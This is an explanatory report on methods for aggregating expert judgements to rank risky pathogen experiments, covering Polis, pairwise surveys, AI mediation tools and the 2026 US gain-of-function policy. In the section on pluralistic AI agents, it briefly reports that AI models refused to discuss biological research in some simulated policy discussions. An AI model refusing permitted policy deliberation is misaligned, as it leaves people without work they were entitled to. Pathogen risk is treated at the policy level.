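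The model is less useful for estimating the probability of a single event. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, point out that the evidence for performance weights comes from estimates of measurable quantities. Organisers need far more calibration questions to score probabilities reliably, because whether one event happens is weak evidence of whether its probability was 10% or 20%. A panel on risky experiments could use the model for infection rates, but a good score on those questions wouldn't show who best understands the chance of a deliberate attack.

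When there is no test, organisers can base the weights on other signs of good judgement. Hanea and colleagues tried weighting people by measures such as the quality of their reasoning, their prior knowledge and their willingness to change their minds. Across three datasets, most of the methods did better than the plain average or the median, but most also performed very similarly to each other. The choice of formula therefore seems to matter less than collecting good estimates.

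### The mean, the median and the geometric mean

The choice of formula matters much more when estimates differ by factors of thousands. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that an experiment will cause a pandemic as 1 in 1 million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 100. There are three common ways to pool them:

- The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by five.
- The median is the middle estimate.
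- The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five probabilities multiplied together.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 380 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,500 |
| Lowest changed to 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 380 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Highest changed to 1 in 10 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,500 |

If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the original estimates give an expected harm of about 26,000 deaths using the mean, 10,000 using the median and 1,800 using the geometric mean. The choice of pooling method can also change a ranking. If all five experts put the risk of a second experiment at 1 in 2,000, that experiment is safer than the first by the mean and the median but riskier by the geometric mean.

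The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. In the example, one expert's estimate accounts for 77% of it. The geometric mean gives the lowest estimates much more influence, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero. The median ignores how extreme the outer estimates are, which limits the effect of careless answers but also of a well-founded warning.

The mean is a natural measure of expected harm if each expert is equally likely to be right. The funder then faces a one in five chance that the risk is 1 in 100, and the low estimates do little to offset that. The geometric mean makes more sense if all the experts are estimating the same quantity with random error, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Funders seldom know which case applies. They could use the mean, show the median beside it, and look closely at the reasoning of any expert whose estimate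 makes up most of the total.

For larger probabilities, the geometric mean has another fault, because the pooled chances of an event happening and not happening can add up to much less than 100%. If two experts give an event a 10% and a 90% chance, the geometric mean is 30% for the event happening and also 30% for it not happening. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this. The odds are 1 to 9 and 9 to 1, so their geometric mean is 1 to 1, or 50%.

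Organisers also have to decide whether to pool experts' estimates before or after multiplying the probabilities in the accident chain. Suppose one expert gives a 0.1% chance of an infection and a 20% chance that it spreads, while another gives 1% and 2%. Both put the combined risk at 1 in 5,000. But the mean estimates for the two steps are 0.55% and 11%, which multiply to about 1 in 1,650, three times either expert's figure. It is therefore better to calculate each expert's combined risk before taking the mean. That isn't possible if safety engineers estimate the chance of infection and virologists estimate the chance of spread, but geometric means give the same result in either order.

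### How much detail to ask for

Breaking a risk into parts makes the questions clearer, but too many parts can exhaust the experts. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, tried three versions of a survey on whether AI systems might persuade people to weaken the controls on them. The first asked for every variable in the model of the risk. Participants found it slow and had trouble reasoning at that level of detail. The second asked for one overall judgement of each scenario, with a list of factors to consider. Participants had too much to weigh at once, and their answers didn't show which factors had affected their judgements.

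In the final version, participants judged how realistic each of five scenarios was, how much more likely persuasion would make a bad decision, how often such decisions arose, and how large the consequences would be. They also ranked the scenarios. None complained about the level of detail.

People who tried earlier versions of the survey said ranking was easier than estimating. Yet the eight experts who took the final survey were less confident in their rankings (average confidence between low and medium) than in their other answers (medium or higher). This is a small group, but the result makes sense because a ranking combines the uncertainty of all its parts. For a risky experiment, a similar compromise would be to ask about each link of the accident chain, but not about the dozens of possible equipment failures behind it.

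### Two routes from judgements to a ranking

An organiser can ask experts to estimate each experiment's expected harm and benefit and then rank the experiments by their estimates, or show experts two experiments at a time and ask which is riskier. Estimates show how much the experiments differ, which a funder needs to know to weigh harm against benefit. Comparing pairs spares experts from giving numbers they don't trust, and the results don't depend on how strict each expert is.

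The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns comparisons into scores:

Chance that an expert picks A over B = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

Suppose 12 experts compare experiments A and B, and nine call A riskier. Another 12 compare B and C, and eight call B riskier. Scores of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit both results, since 6/(6+2) is 75% and 2/(2+1) is 67%. The model then predicts that 86% of experts would call A riskier than C, although nobody compared them. Experts can therefore skip many comparisons, which saves a lot of work because 20 experiments form 190 pairs. If experts had also compared A and C, the three results might not fit together exactly, and a computer would find the scores that made the results most likely.

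The scores measure how consistently experts judge one experiment to be riskier than another, not how much more harm it would do. If every expert agrees that experiment A is slightly riskier than experiment B, the ratio of A's score to B's has no upper limit, even if A would cause only 1% more expected deaths.

Organisers can recover relative sizes by asking experts how many times as large one item is as another. The forecaster Nuño Sempere used this method in an experiment published in 2022, asking six researchers from the effective altruism community to compare the value of 15 very different research works. Their answers varied greatly, and individual researchers contradicted themselves when similar comparisons came up in a different form. Someone who values one paper ten times as much as a second, and the second five times as much as a third, should value the first 50 times as much as the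 third. Checks like this show whether a person has a stable opinion, which a single round of scores cannot do.

Better information might make such judgements more stable. In 2001 a team at Carnegie Mellon University that included Baruch Fischhoff published a method in which specialists describe every risk on a standard sheet, using the same attributes. Participants read the sheets and rank the risks by overall judgement. They also say how much each attribute matters, which gives a second, calculated ranking. Groups then discuss the risks and produce their own ranking.

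The team tested the method on 218 risk managers, using 22 health and safety risks at a fictional middle school. The overall and calculated rankings were fairly consistent with each other, and different people and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. The participants were also satisfied with the process. This is more encouraging than Sempere's result, but the managers had an easier task because they all worked from the same description of each risk, whereas experts assessing a new virus would disagree about the numbers in the description.

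Some organisers collect scores but don't publish a ranking. For the 2020 bioengineering scan, Kemp and colleagues asked 38 participants from 13 countries to look for new developments that could have a large effect on society. The participants proposed 83 issues and scored each from 0 to 1,000 for a mixture of plausibility, novelty and impact. After discussing a shortlist at a workshop, they scored the issues again. The published list has 20 issues, grouped only by when they might matter: five within five years, nine in five to ten years, and six later. Kemp and colleagues left the issues unranked to avoid a false impression of precision and to keep readers from overinterpreting small differences in score.

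This is a sensible way to report close scores, but someone still has to choose which issues make the list. An issue that just missed the cut may be as important as one that just made it. Publishing the near misses would show how arbitrary the boundary was.

*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security, Artificial Intelligence, and Human Performance Enhancement* used similar scores but did rank the issues, and took the top 12 forward for discussion. It first adjusted for the average and spread of each participant's scores, so that someone who gave three issues 100, 200 and 300 counted the same as someone who gave them 700, 800 and 900. This stops people from gaining influence by using more of the scale, but it also discards any difference between a person who thinks all the issues are minor and one who thinks they are all serious.

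None of these formulas can correct for items that differ in breadth. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, which reports an earlier scan from 2017, notes that broad issues typically score higher than specific ones because they contain many smaller issues. Similarly, "influenza research" would have a larger expected benefit and harm than any one influenza experiment. Organisers therefore need to divide the work into projects of similar breadth before asking anyone to rank them.

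## Online platforms for finding consensus

In structured elicitation, experts give numerical estimates, and the process can take months. On consensus platforms such as Polis (also written Pol.is), which Sandbrink suggested for comparing research projects, participants only vote on short statements. The platform then looks for statements that opposing groups both accept.

### How Polis works

The organiser of a Polis conversation asks a question and supplies some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but can't reply to other people's, which makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software analyses the votes:

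1. It puts the votes in a matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. If someone has not seen a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote on it. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.
2. It reduces the matrix to a two-dimensional map by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the votes vary most. People who vote alike appear close together. Filling gaps with averages pulls people with few votes towards the middle, so the software moves them back out. It doubles the distance from the centre for someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements.
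3. It sorts people into groups by k-means clustering, which puts each person in the group whose centre is nearest on the map. It tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that separates people most clearly.
4. It scores each statement by how well every group accepts it.

The score multiplies together one fraction for each group:

Consensus score = product over groups of (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

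Small and colleagues call this group-aware consensus, while *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) uses the name group-informed consensus. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Suppose 50 people form groups of 40 and 10, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Agree in the group of 40 | Agree in the group of 10 | Overall support | Score |
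|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 38 | 2 | 80% | 39/42 × 3/12 = 0.23 |
| Statement B | 28 | 7 | 70% | 29/42 × 8/12 = 0.46 |

Statement B has less support overall but scores twice as high, because most people in both groups accept it. In an ordinary vote, the larger group would have passed statement A over the smaller group's objections.

The score is unreliable when few people have voted. A statement that nobody has seen scores 0.25, slightly more than statement A. If only two people in each group have seen a statement and all four accepted it, it scores 0.56, more than statement B. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so organisers can't compare scores from different conversations. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), for which Americans used Polis to propose rules for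 an AI chatbot, the scores of 275 statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 and averaged 0.64.

### Polis in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis was a 2015 consultation on whether and how the ride-hailing company Uber should operate in Taiwan. It was part of vTaiwan, a public consultation process that civic activists had helped to set up. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of people who had cast too few votes, 98 statements and 1,238 people remained.

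The participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but Small and colleagues report that both groups wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers. According to MIT Technology Review, almost everyone approved of seven statements. Audrey Tang, who later became Taiwan's digital minister, brought these statements to talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted similar rules.

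Few consultation tools have led to a result like this, but it was not due to Polis alone. The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, says that vTaiwan requires staff from the responsible government agencies to take part and includes meetings in person. Nobody ran the same consultation without Polis for comparison. The two-dimensional map also captured only about 28% of the variation in votes, so people who were close together on it could still disagree about a lot.

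More recent vTaiwan exercises have been smaller. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a December 2024 exercise on AI regulation in which 104 people voted online and 44 came to a workshop. Polis sorted the online voters into five groups, averaging about 21 people each.

### Weaknesses of the method

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed the votes from 119 Polis conversations, most with a few hundred participants. Of the statements with at least ten votes, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. A panel could therefore accept a statement about risky research without settling any disputed question.

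The groups are also less reliable than they appear. The software updates them as votes come in, starting each time from its previous grouping, so the result depends on the order of events as well as on the votes. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the published data. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, he got a different number in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, but the consensus score depends on the groups, so a different grouping could change the list of agreed statements. The software also looks for at least two groups, even when people's views do not form distinct groups.

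Organisers have a lot of influence over the result. They typically wrote 23 opening statements, and they rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted. The software does not show participants whether a moderator has accepted or rejected their statement. Small and colleagues admit that the method relies on well-meaning moderators.

Polis also shows popular statements more often. Other things being equal, a statement accepted by all of its first ten voters is 121 times as likely to be shown next as one rejected by all ten. This saves time in a large consultation, but in a review of dangerous research, Polis could rarely show a warning that only a few specialists understand. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug made every statement equally likely to appear, so conversations from that period may not be comparable with others.

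Participants spend little time on each vote. The median first visit lasted about four minutes, the median number of votes was 28, and fewer than one in ten people came back. This may be enough time to decide whether drivers need insurance, but not to judge the chance that a new virus escapes.

### Pairwise surveys and proportional lists

Small and colleagues also concede that Polis is poor at ranking options. Someone who agrees with two statements can't say which matters more. For rankings, they point to All Our Ideas, which, like Polis, is a wiki survey, meaning that participants can add their own options. It shows people two options at a time and asks them to pick one. Organisers can convert these choices into scores with a method such as the Bradley–Terry model.

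Pairwise surveys suit a ranking of experiments better than Polis does, but they can hide a split between groups. If 40 virologists all call one experiment riskier than another and ten biosecurity experts all say the opposite, the first experiment is rated riskier in 80% of the comparisons. Ranking the experiments separately for each profession would reveal the disagreement. A pairwise survey also can't show whether people would accept the winning option, because they may dislike both.

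A consensus score has the opposite fault, since it can hide a serious objection. Suppose all ten biosecurity experts want to stop an experiment and none of the virologists do. The statement "Stop this experiment" would score 0.02 and land at the bottom of the list. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared several rules for choosing which opinions to report in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. No rule was best on every measure, and they warn that rules that favor consensus can erase minority views.

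One alternative they tested is justified representation. If 50 people vote and the organiser reports five statements, then any ten people who all accept the same statement must include at least one who accepts something on the list. The objection to the experiment may still be left out, but the list can't consist only of statements that none of the ten objectors accept. Hafid and colleagues got the best balance of proportionality and variety from a stricter version that also avoids near-duplicates. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary based on similar voting theory than by the Polis summary.

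### AI systems that draft a common position

The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, writes a new statement for the group instead of choosing among the statements people submit. Participants first write down their opinions. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows participants the winning statement. They criticise it, and the system produces a revised version in the same way.

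*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system on social and political questions with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators by a modest margin, in 56% of cases according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, which adds that the AI's statements were clearer but represented the minority's position no better. Disagreement fell in groups with AI mediation but not in groups without a mediator.

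*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the DeepMind team, describes the experiment's limits. The groups had no more than five members, and a statement meant to please thousands of people might be short and bland. Participants never spoke to each other, and the system did not check facts. The lack of fact-checking is the most serious limit for risky experiments, because a group could agree on a clear, fair statement based on a wrong infection rate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection that Volpe raised in 2025. Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the system is named, did not think that debate should be steered towards consensus, so a system built to maximise agreement may work against the kind of debate he had in mind.

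Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, gave each person an AI agent to argue on their behalf. They began with 1,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people. When the agents had to write a policy in words, they agreed at the first opportunity every time. Disagreement lasted only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Although the people were simulated, the result suggests that a panel would reveal more by dividing a fixed amount of money or risk among experiments than by drafting principles.

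In a second test, 746 real people tried three ways of setting such a budget. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves, with sending an agent second and giving their views to a single AI last. On perceived fairness, the agents closed 82% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. But further simulations showed that agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, so people skilled at instructing agents would gain an advantage. The researchers also lost 53 of 6,000 simulated discussions because the AI models refused to discuss biological research, and a review devoted to dangerous viruses might lose many more.

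### Five statements about risky experiments

There seems to be no published trial in which experts used Polis or a similar platform to rank risky experiments. A panel of virologists and biosecurity experts could vote on statements like those below, which all fit within Polis's 140-character limit.

| | Statement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody should make H5N1 spread better between mammals if a weakened strain could answer the same question. | Safer alternatives |
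| 2 | Making a coronavirus spread better is riskier than making a seasonal flu virus resist drugs. | Relative risk |
| 3 | Research on H5N1 is more likely to cause a pandemic through an accident than through deliberate misuse. | Source of the harm |
| 4 | Funders should reject any experiment with over a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic, whatever its benefits. | Acceptable risk |
| 5 | Knowing which mutations help bird flu spread would lead a government to stockpile a new vaccine within five years. | Expected benefit |

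Even if both professions accept all five statements, supporters and critics of the ferret experiments could agree on statement 1 and still disagree about whether a weakened strain can answer the question. In Troy Sutton's H7N9 study, a weakened strain could not answer it.

Two experts could also accept statement 4 but reach opposite decisions about the same experiment. If one estimates its risk at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 1 million, the first would have to reject it and the second could fund it. Someone who thinks accidents are slightly more likely than misuse would vote the same way on statement 3 as someone who thinks they are a hundred times more likely. The share of people who agree with a statement is also not the probability that it is true. If 90% of the panel accept statement 5, the chance that a government stockpiles the vaccine could still be 60%, because people may agree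 whenever they think stockpiling is more likely than not.

Microbiologists have reached this kind of vague agreement without software. The American Society for Microbiology's *Expert Roundtable* reports that scientists at a workshop accepted that some experiments should not go ahead, but left open which experiments were justified, a question that has to be settled to produce a ranking.

Statement 2 is the most useful for a ranking because it compares two kinds of work directly. But comparing 20 kinds of research this way would take far more statements than the 28 that the typical Polis participant votes on. A pairwise survey could spread the comparisons among participants more efficiently.

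Votes are most helpful as a first step, to find out what the experts need to discuss. If the panel splits over statement 3, the organisers should ask for separate probabilities of accident and misuse, using a method such as the IDEA protocol. If both professions reject statement 5, claims about the benefits of this research need another look.

Small and colleagues say that Polis needs at least dozens of participants and tens of statements, but few countries have dozens of specialists in the most dangerous viruses. With a small panel, organisers could skip the clustering and calculate the consensus score using professions as the groups, which would also make the result reproducible. A first trial could give the same statements to two separate panels and ask each expert for a private probability alongside the vote. This would show whether the panels accept the same statements and how widely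 experts' probabilities vary when they agree on a statement.

### Who should take part

Some of the virologists on such a panel would be voting on their own funding. In *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries*, Eyal, Leshabari and Sarker (2024) argue that people from outside virology and outside the United States should help to shape American rules on this research. They point to a 2023 request for comments in which the White House invited anyone to reply but expressed particular interest in hearing from the institutions that the rules would cover.

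Their main argument is about who bears the risk. A pandemic from an American laboratory would threaten everyone, and perhaps poorer countries most, because many people there live close together and could not get vaccines or drugs quickly. For the same reason, most of their citizens would wait years for any medical benefit from the research. An experiment can therefore be good for the world on average and bad for most countries. Suppose an experiment is expected to save 10,000 people, 9,000 of them in rich countries, and to kill 6,000 people, 5,000 of them in poorer countries. It would save 4,000 lives overall, but rich countries would gain 8,000 and poorer countries would lose 4,000.

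Eyal and colleagues add that weighing risks against benefits takes knowledge of statistics, security and pandemic response, which virologists typically lack. They also think most virologists would benefit from outside scrutiny, because only a few laboratories do the dangerous work but the whole field suffers from public suspicion of it.

Outsiders have a stronger claim to decide how much risk is acceptable than to estimate the risk. In Undark's *Risky Science and Public Consent*, the law professor Alta Charo said the public should decide how much it values a benefit and how much risk it will accept, but technical experts should judge particular experiments. She recalled people asking whether the bite of a genetically engineered mosquito could turn them into a mosquito. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk replied that misunderstanding is a reason to explain the science better, not to take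 the decision away from the public. Pamuk would have opposing experts argue their cases before a jury of citizens.

Charo's division of labour fits the sample statements well. Statement 4 is about values, and people from any country can vote on it once someone has explained the numbers. Statement 3 needs specialists, who should include security experts as well as virologists. Organisers could run two conversations, one for each kind of question.

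Outsiders can sharply lower a statement's consensus score if there are enough of them to form a group. A statement with 80% support in each of two groups scores about 0.64. If a third group joins and only 20% of its members agree, the score falls to 0.13, however small that group is. This would protect participants who come from poorer countries, but organised campaigners could also use it to block any statement they disliked. Polis identifies people by a browser cookie unless the organiser requires a login, so someone who clears the cookie can vote again. A panel on dangerous research would need to verify its members' identities.

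### The hazard of publishing a ranking

A ranking of experiments by risk shows which ones specialists consider most dangerous. Even if every entry is already public, an attacker could learn from the order which ideas to take seriously. Atanda and colleagues recount that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications, though the planned large-scale release never happened. An expert ranking would save someone like him much of the search.

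An open platform adds to the hazard because participants can post new ideas, and someone who wants to warn the panel about an overlooked danger could end up publishing it. In about half of the conversations that Gelauff studied, other people could see a statement as soon as its author submitted it. Rejecting a statement afterwards hides it from voters, but it stays in the data that the organiser can release for download.

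Polis is open-source, so organisers can reduce the hazard by running it on their own server, admitting only people they have checked, and approving each statement before anyone else sees it. They can also describe research by its aim and outcome and leave out methods. Atanda and colleagues want researchers to assess information hazards before a project begins, while it is under way, and at the end, with independent reviewers for difficult cases. A panel could likewise check the opening statements, then new ones, then the results before release.

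If the ranking is secret, outsiders can't challenge it, and the people who bear most of the risk again have no say. A reasonable compromise is to debate acceptable risk and broad categories of research in public, and to leave specific experiments to a closed panel that publishes its methods and membership. Gryphon's public assessment already compared viruses and traits at the level of broad categories, so an attacker would probably learn little new from a public ranking at that level.

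## From a ranking to a decision about funding

A ranking of experiments doesn't show how far down the list a funder should go. With ordinary grants, an agency funds the best proposals until the money runs out. If it treated risky experiments the same way, it would fund more of them whenever its budget grew, without anyone having decided that the added danger was acceptable.

A government can refuse to fund whole categories of experiment, or have reviewers judge each experiment separately. It can also charge laboratories for the risk they create and let funders decide whether the research is worth its full cost.

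A ban is cruder than case-by-case review, but it does less harm if reviewers often miss the worst cases. Suppose a category contains 100 experiments, of which 99 would each save a net 100 lives and one would cause a net loss of 100,000. A ban on the whole category gives up the 9,900 lives that the good experiments would save. If reviewers approved all the good experiments but had a 20% chance of also approving the bad one, the expected result would be a net loss of 10,100 lives. Review beats the ban in this example only if the chance of approving the bad experiment is below 9.9%, and experts disagree so much about borderline projects that a funder can't assume reviewers would be that reliable.

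### The US policy of July 20, 2026

The United States has chosen a ban combined with review. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research". To count as dangerous, research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes in a biological agent, such as a microbe or toxin:

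1. more harmful effects, which include the creation of mirror organisms (discussed below)
2. disruption of a useful immune response or of a vaccine's protection
3. resistance to useful drugs or other measures, or an ability to evade detection
4. greater stability, transmissibility or ability to disperse
5. a change in the species or tissues that it infects
6. greater susceptibility to it among people, animals or plants
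7. the re-creation of an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". Examples include a surge of patients that impairs the health system and trade losses for an important farm product. An outbreak that strains hospitals for a month and a pandemic that kills a billion people could both meet this condition, so the definition can't be used to tell which of two dangerous experiments is worse.

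Expert reviewers of virus papers had disagreed about whether to judge the plan or the result. The wording settles this by making either one enough, but it doesn't settle which strain reviewers should compare a modified virus with.

Research that could potentially lead to one of the seven outcomes, with similar consequences, can still receive money after a review. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. The review has several stages:

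1. The researcher decides whether the proposal meets either definition and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and a review group at the institution, with at least five members, write an initial risk-benefit analysis.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that no dangerous work takes place.
4. A single federal panel, the independent third-party review body, makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days. Troy Sutton's H7N9 proposal spent three years in review under earlier rules.
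5. The agency decides whether to fund the work.

The federal panel mainly checks that a project falls outside the banned category. But the government adds in a footnote that some research will help produce medical countermeasures, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. The government doesn't say whether a large enough benefit can take an experiment out of the banned category. If it can, the ban amounts to strict case-by-case review.

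The ban applies only to federal money. Institutions that receive federal funds for life sciences must check their other research and report once a year any that is dangerous or potentially dangerous. The government only encourages laboratories without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all such work would take new legislation. It exempts most purely computational work, bars funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", and allows other risky research abroad only after checking that the institution can oversee it properly.

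Officials announced the policy on July 28, but the deadlines run from July 20:

| Task | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the federal review body | 90 days | October 18, 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance to institutions | 120 days | November 17, 2026 |
| Institutions set up their own review groups | 180 days | January 16, 2027 |

The policy gives agencies 180 days for their guidance in its opening section but 120 in its section on implementation, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses the shorter period. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that implementation would come in mid-November, which matches the deadline for guidance, but the policy has no single starting date. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency flagged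 under the May 2025 executive order will stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of either, though the evidence is indirect. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the policy as a future change and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. Its latest dated entry was from November 16, the day before the guidance was due, so it could have missed a last-minute announcement.

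### The dispute over the policy

The government argues that the possible benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research anywhere. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) adds in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that one clear standard replaces several complex and subjective policies, and that an impartial panel will help restore public trust. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said one of the policy's three principles is that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The other two are that the whole research enterprise must monitor risks and that everyone involved is accountable for reporting them.

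The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but objects that the policy's definitions are broad, its penalties high, and its line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research ambiguous. It expects the policy to stop work the country needs to respond to outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, was also worried about the wording. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quotes his view that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

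Lipsitch and ASM are right about the wording. The line between the two categories depends on the phrases "substantial risk" and "non-trivial likelihood", and neither has a number attached. One panel might take them to mean 10% and 1%, and another 50% and 5%. The first panel would ban an experiment with a 20% chance of making a virus more transmissible, while the second would send it for review. If the chance were 3%, the first would review it and the second would allow it. The agencies could fix this in their guidance by giving a range of probabilities for each phrase.

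Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, went further and told Reardon that the policy seemed intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. The government agency ASPR says that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research and doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products. Whatever the intention, the penalties could discourage harmless work, because researchers may lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results, but face no penalty for abandoning a useful experiment.

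Broad rules have already disrupted research. In July 2025, ASM (2025) wrote to Bhattacharya on behalf of 40 organisations to protest that agencies had suspended dozens of grants under the executive order, including some for research long seen as essential to public health. If the review body still doesn't exist, researchers whose projects were flagged cannot get approval, so the policy effectively bans both categories for them.

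The Columbia University epidemiologist Ian Lipkin and the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff defended the research in the *Baltimore Sun* in August 2026. They argued that American scientists already had to demonstrate great benefits and submit rigorous safety plans, and that laboratory staff have an incentive to get those plans right because they would be the first to fall ill. They also warned that when laboratories close, staff disperse and expertise disappears.

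The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson answered them almost line by line. He accused them of confusing gain-of-function research in general, which remains legal and fundable, with the small, dangerous part that the government has banned. He challenged them to name one case in which the dangerous part had helped to produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. He also asked why the US infectious disease institute had approved the H5N1 experiments if review was so rigorous.

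The distinction between the two kinds of research is important, but Wain-Hobson goes too far in saying the dangerous kind has no public benefit. Gryphon found that influenza strains resistant to drugs in development were uniquely critical for getting those drugs approved, and resistance is the third outcome on the government's list. Whether such work is banned depends on how reviewers judge its consequences and interpret the footnote on countermeasures. Wain-Hobson also called the loss of expertise irrelevant, which is true only if the ban stays as narrow as he expects.

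The incentive that Lipkin and Fischhoff describe is real but limited. Researchers have good reason to avoid infecting themselves but much less reason to choose a less dangerous virus, because if an accident starts a pandemic, nearly all the victims will be people outside the laboratory.

Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026), infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. But better facilities and training would do little to prevent misuse. An outside committee can also ask whether anyone should do the experiment at all, a gap that a laboratory's own safety staff cannot fill.

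### When applicants assess their own work

Applicants know their methods and laboratories better than any outside reviewer, so it makes sense to ask them for information. Letting them write the first estimate of benefit and harm is riskier, because they want the grant and can make a project look good without lying. In the earlier invented example, the researchers could truthfully write that their work might save a million lives, although its expected benefit was 500 lives.

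Later reviewers may find errors in an applicant's assessment but are less likely to notice what is missing, such as a safer alternative or a way to misuse the results. The institution's review group might notice these omissions, and its members aren't allowed to have a conflict of interest with the research. But they may be the applicant's colleagues, and their institution also benefits from the grant.

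Projects that applicants declare harmless get the least scrutiny. An official at the institution has to certify every application, and the funding agency checks the researcher's declaration if it is considering the project. The federal review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the declarations of harmlessness each year. If researchers filed 10,000 of these and ten were wrong, even auditors who never made a mistake would have to read 2,500 files to find, on average, two or three of the ten.

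The government relies on penalties to keep applicants honest. A researcher or institution that makes a deliberately false statement can lose federal research funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that institutions might also face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. These penalties should deter lying, but they do little about sincere optimism. They may also lead cautious institutions to report too many projects and overload the review body.

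The molecular biologist Alina Chan has called for binding rules, written and enforced by a regulator independent of both scientists and their funders, according to The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*. The new review body only partly meets this demand. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision on each project.

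A simple improvement would be for applicants to describe the experiment, the safeguards and the alternatives, and for people with no stake in the project to estimate the probabilities. Those people could write down their figures before seeing the applicant's, as experts do in the first round of the IDEA protocol.

Publishing the reasoning would also help. GAO recommended that the health department share key information from its risk reviews with researchers, Congress and the public, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. The new review body must publish its members' names and report on its recommendations every year, but outsiders would need the estimates behind those recommendations to tell whether it treats similar experiments alike.

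### Criteria for human and AI reviewers

RAND's working paper *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (September 2026) addresses the vague wording by recommending that federal agencies adopt a transparent decision process with defined, objective criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. The criteria are meant to help both expert reviewers and AI systems.

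A criterion is objective if two people with the same facts will apply it in the same way. "Does this make the virus more transmissible?" isn't objective because it lacks a point of comparison. To give an invented alternative, reviewers could ask whether there is at least a 10% chance that the modified virus will spread better between mammals than the most transmissible natural strain of the same virus. They could still disagree about the probability, but they would be answering the same question.

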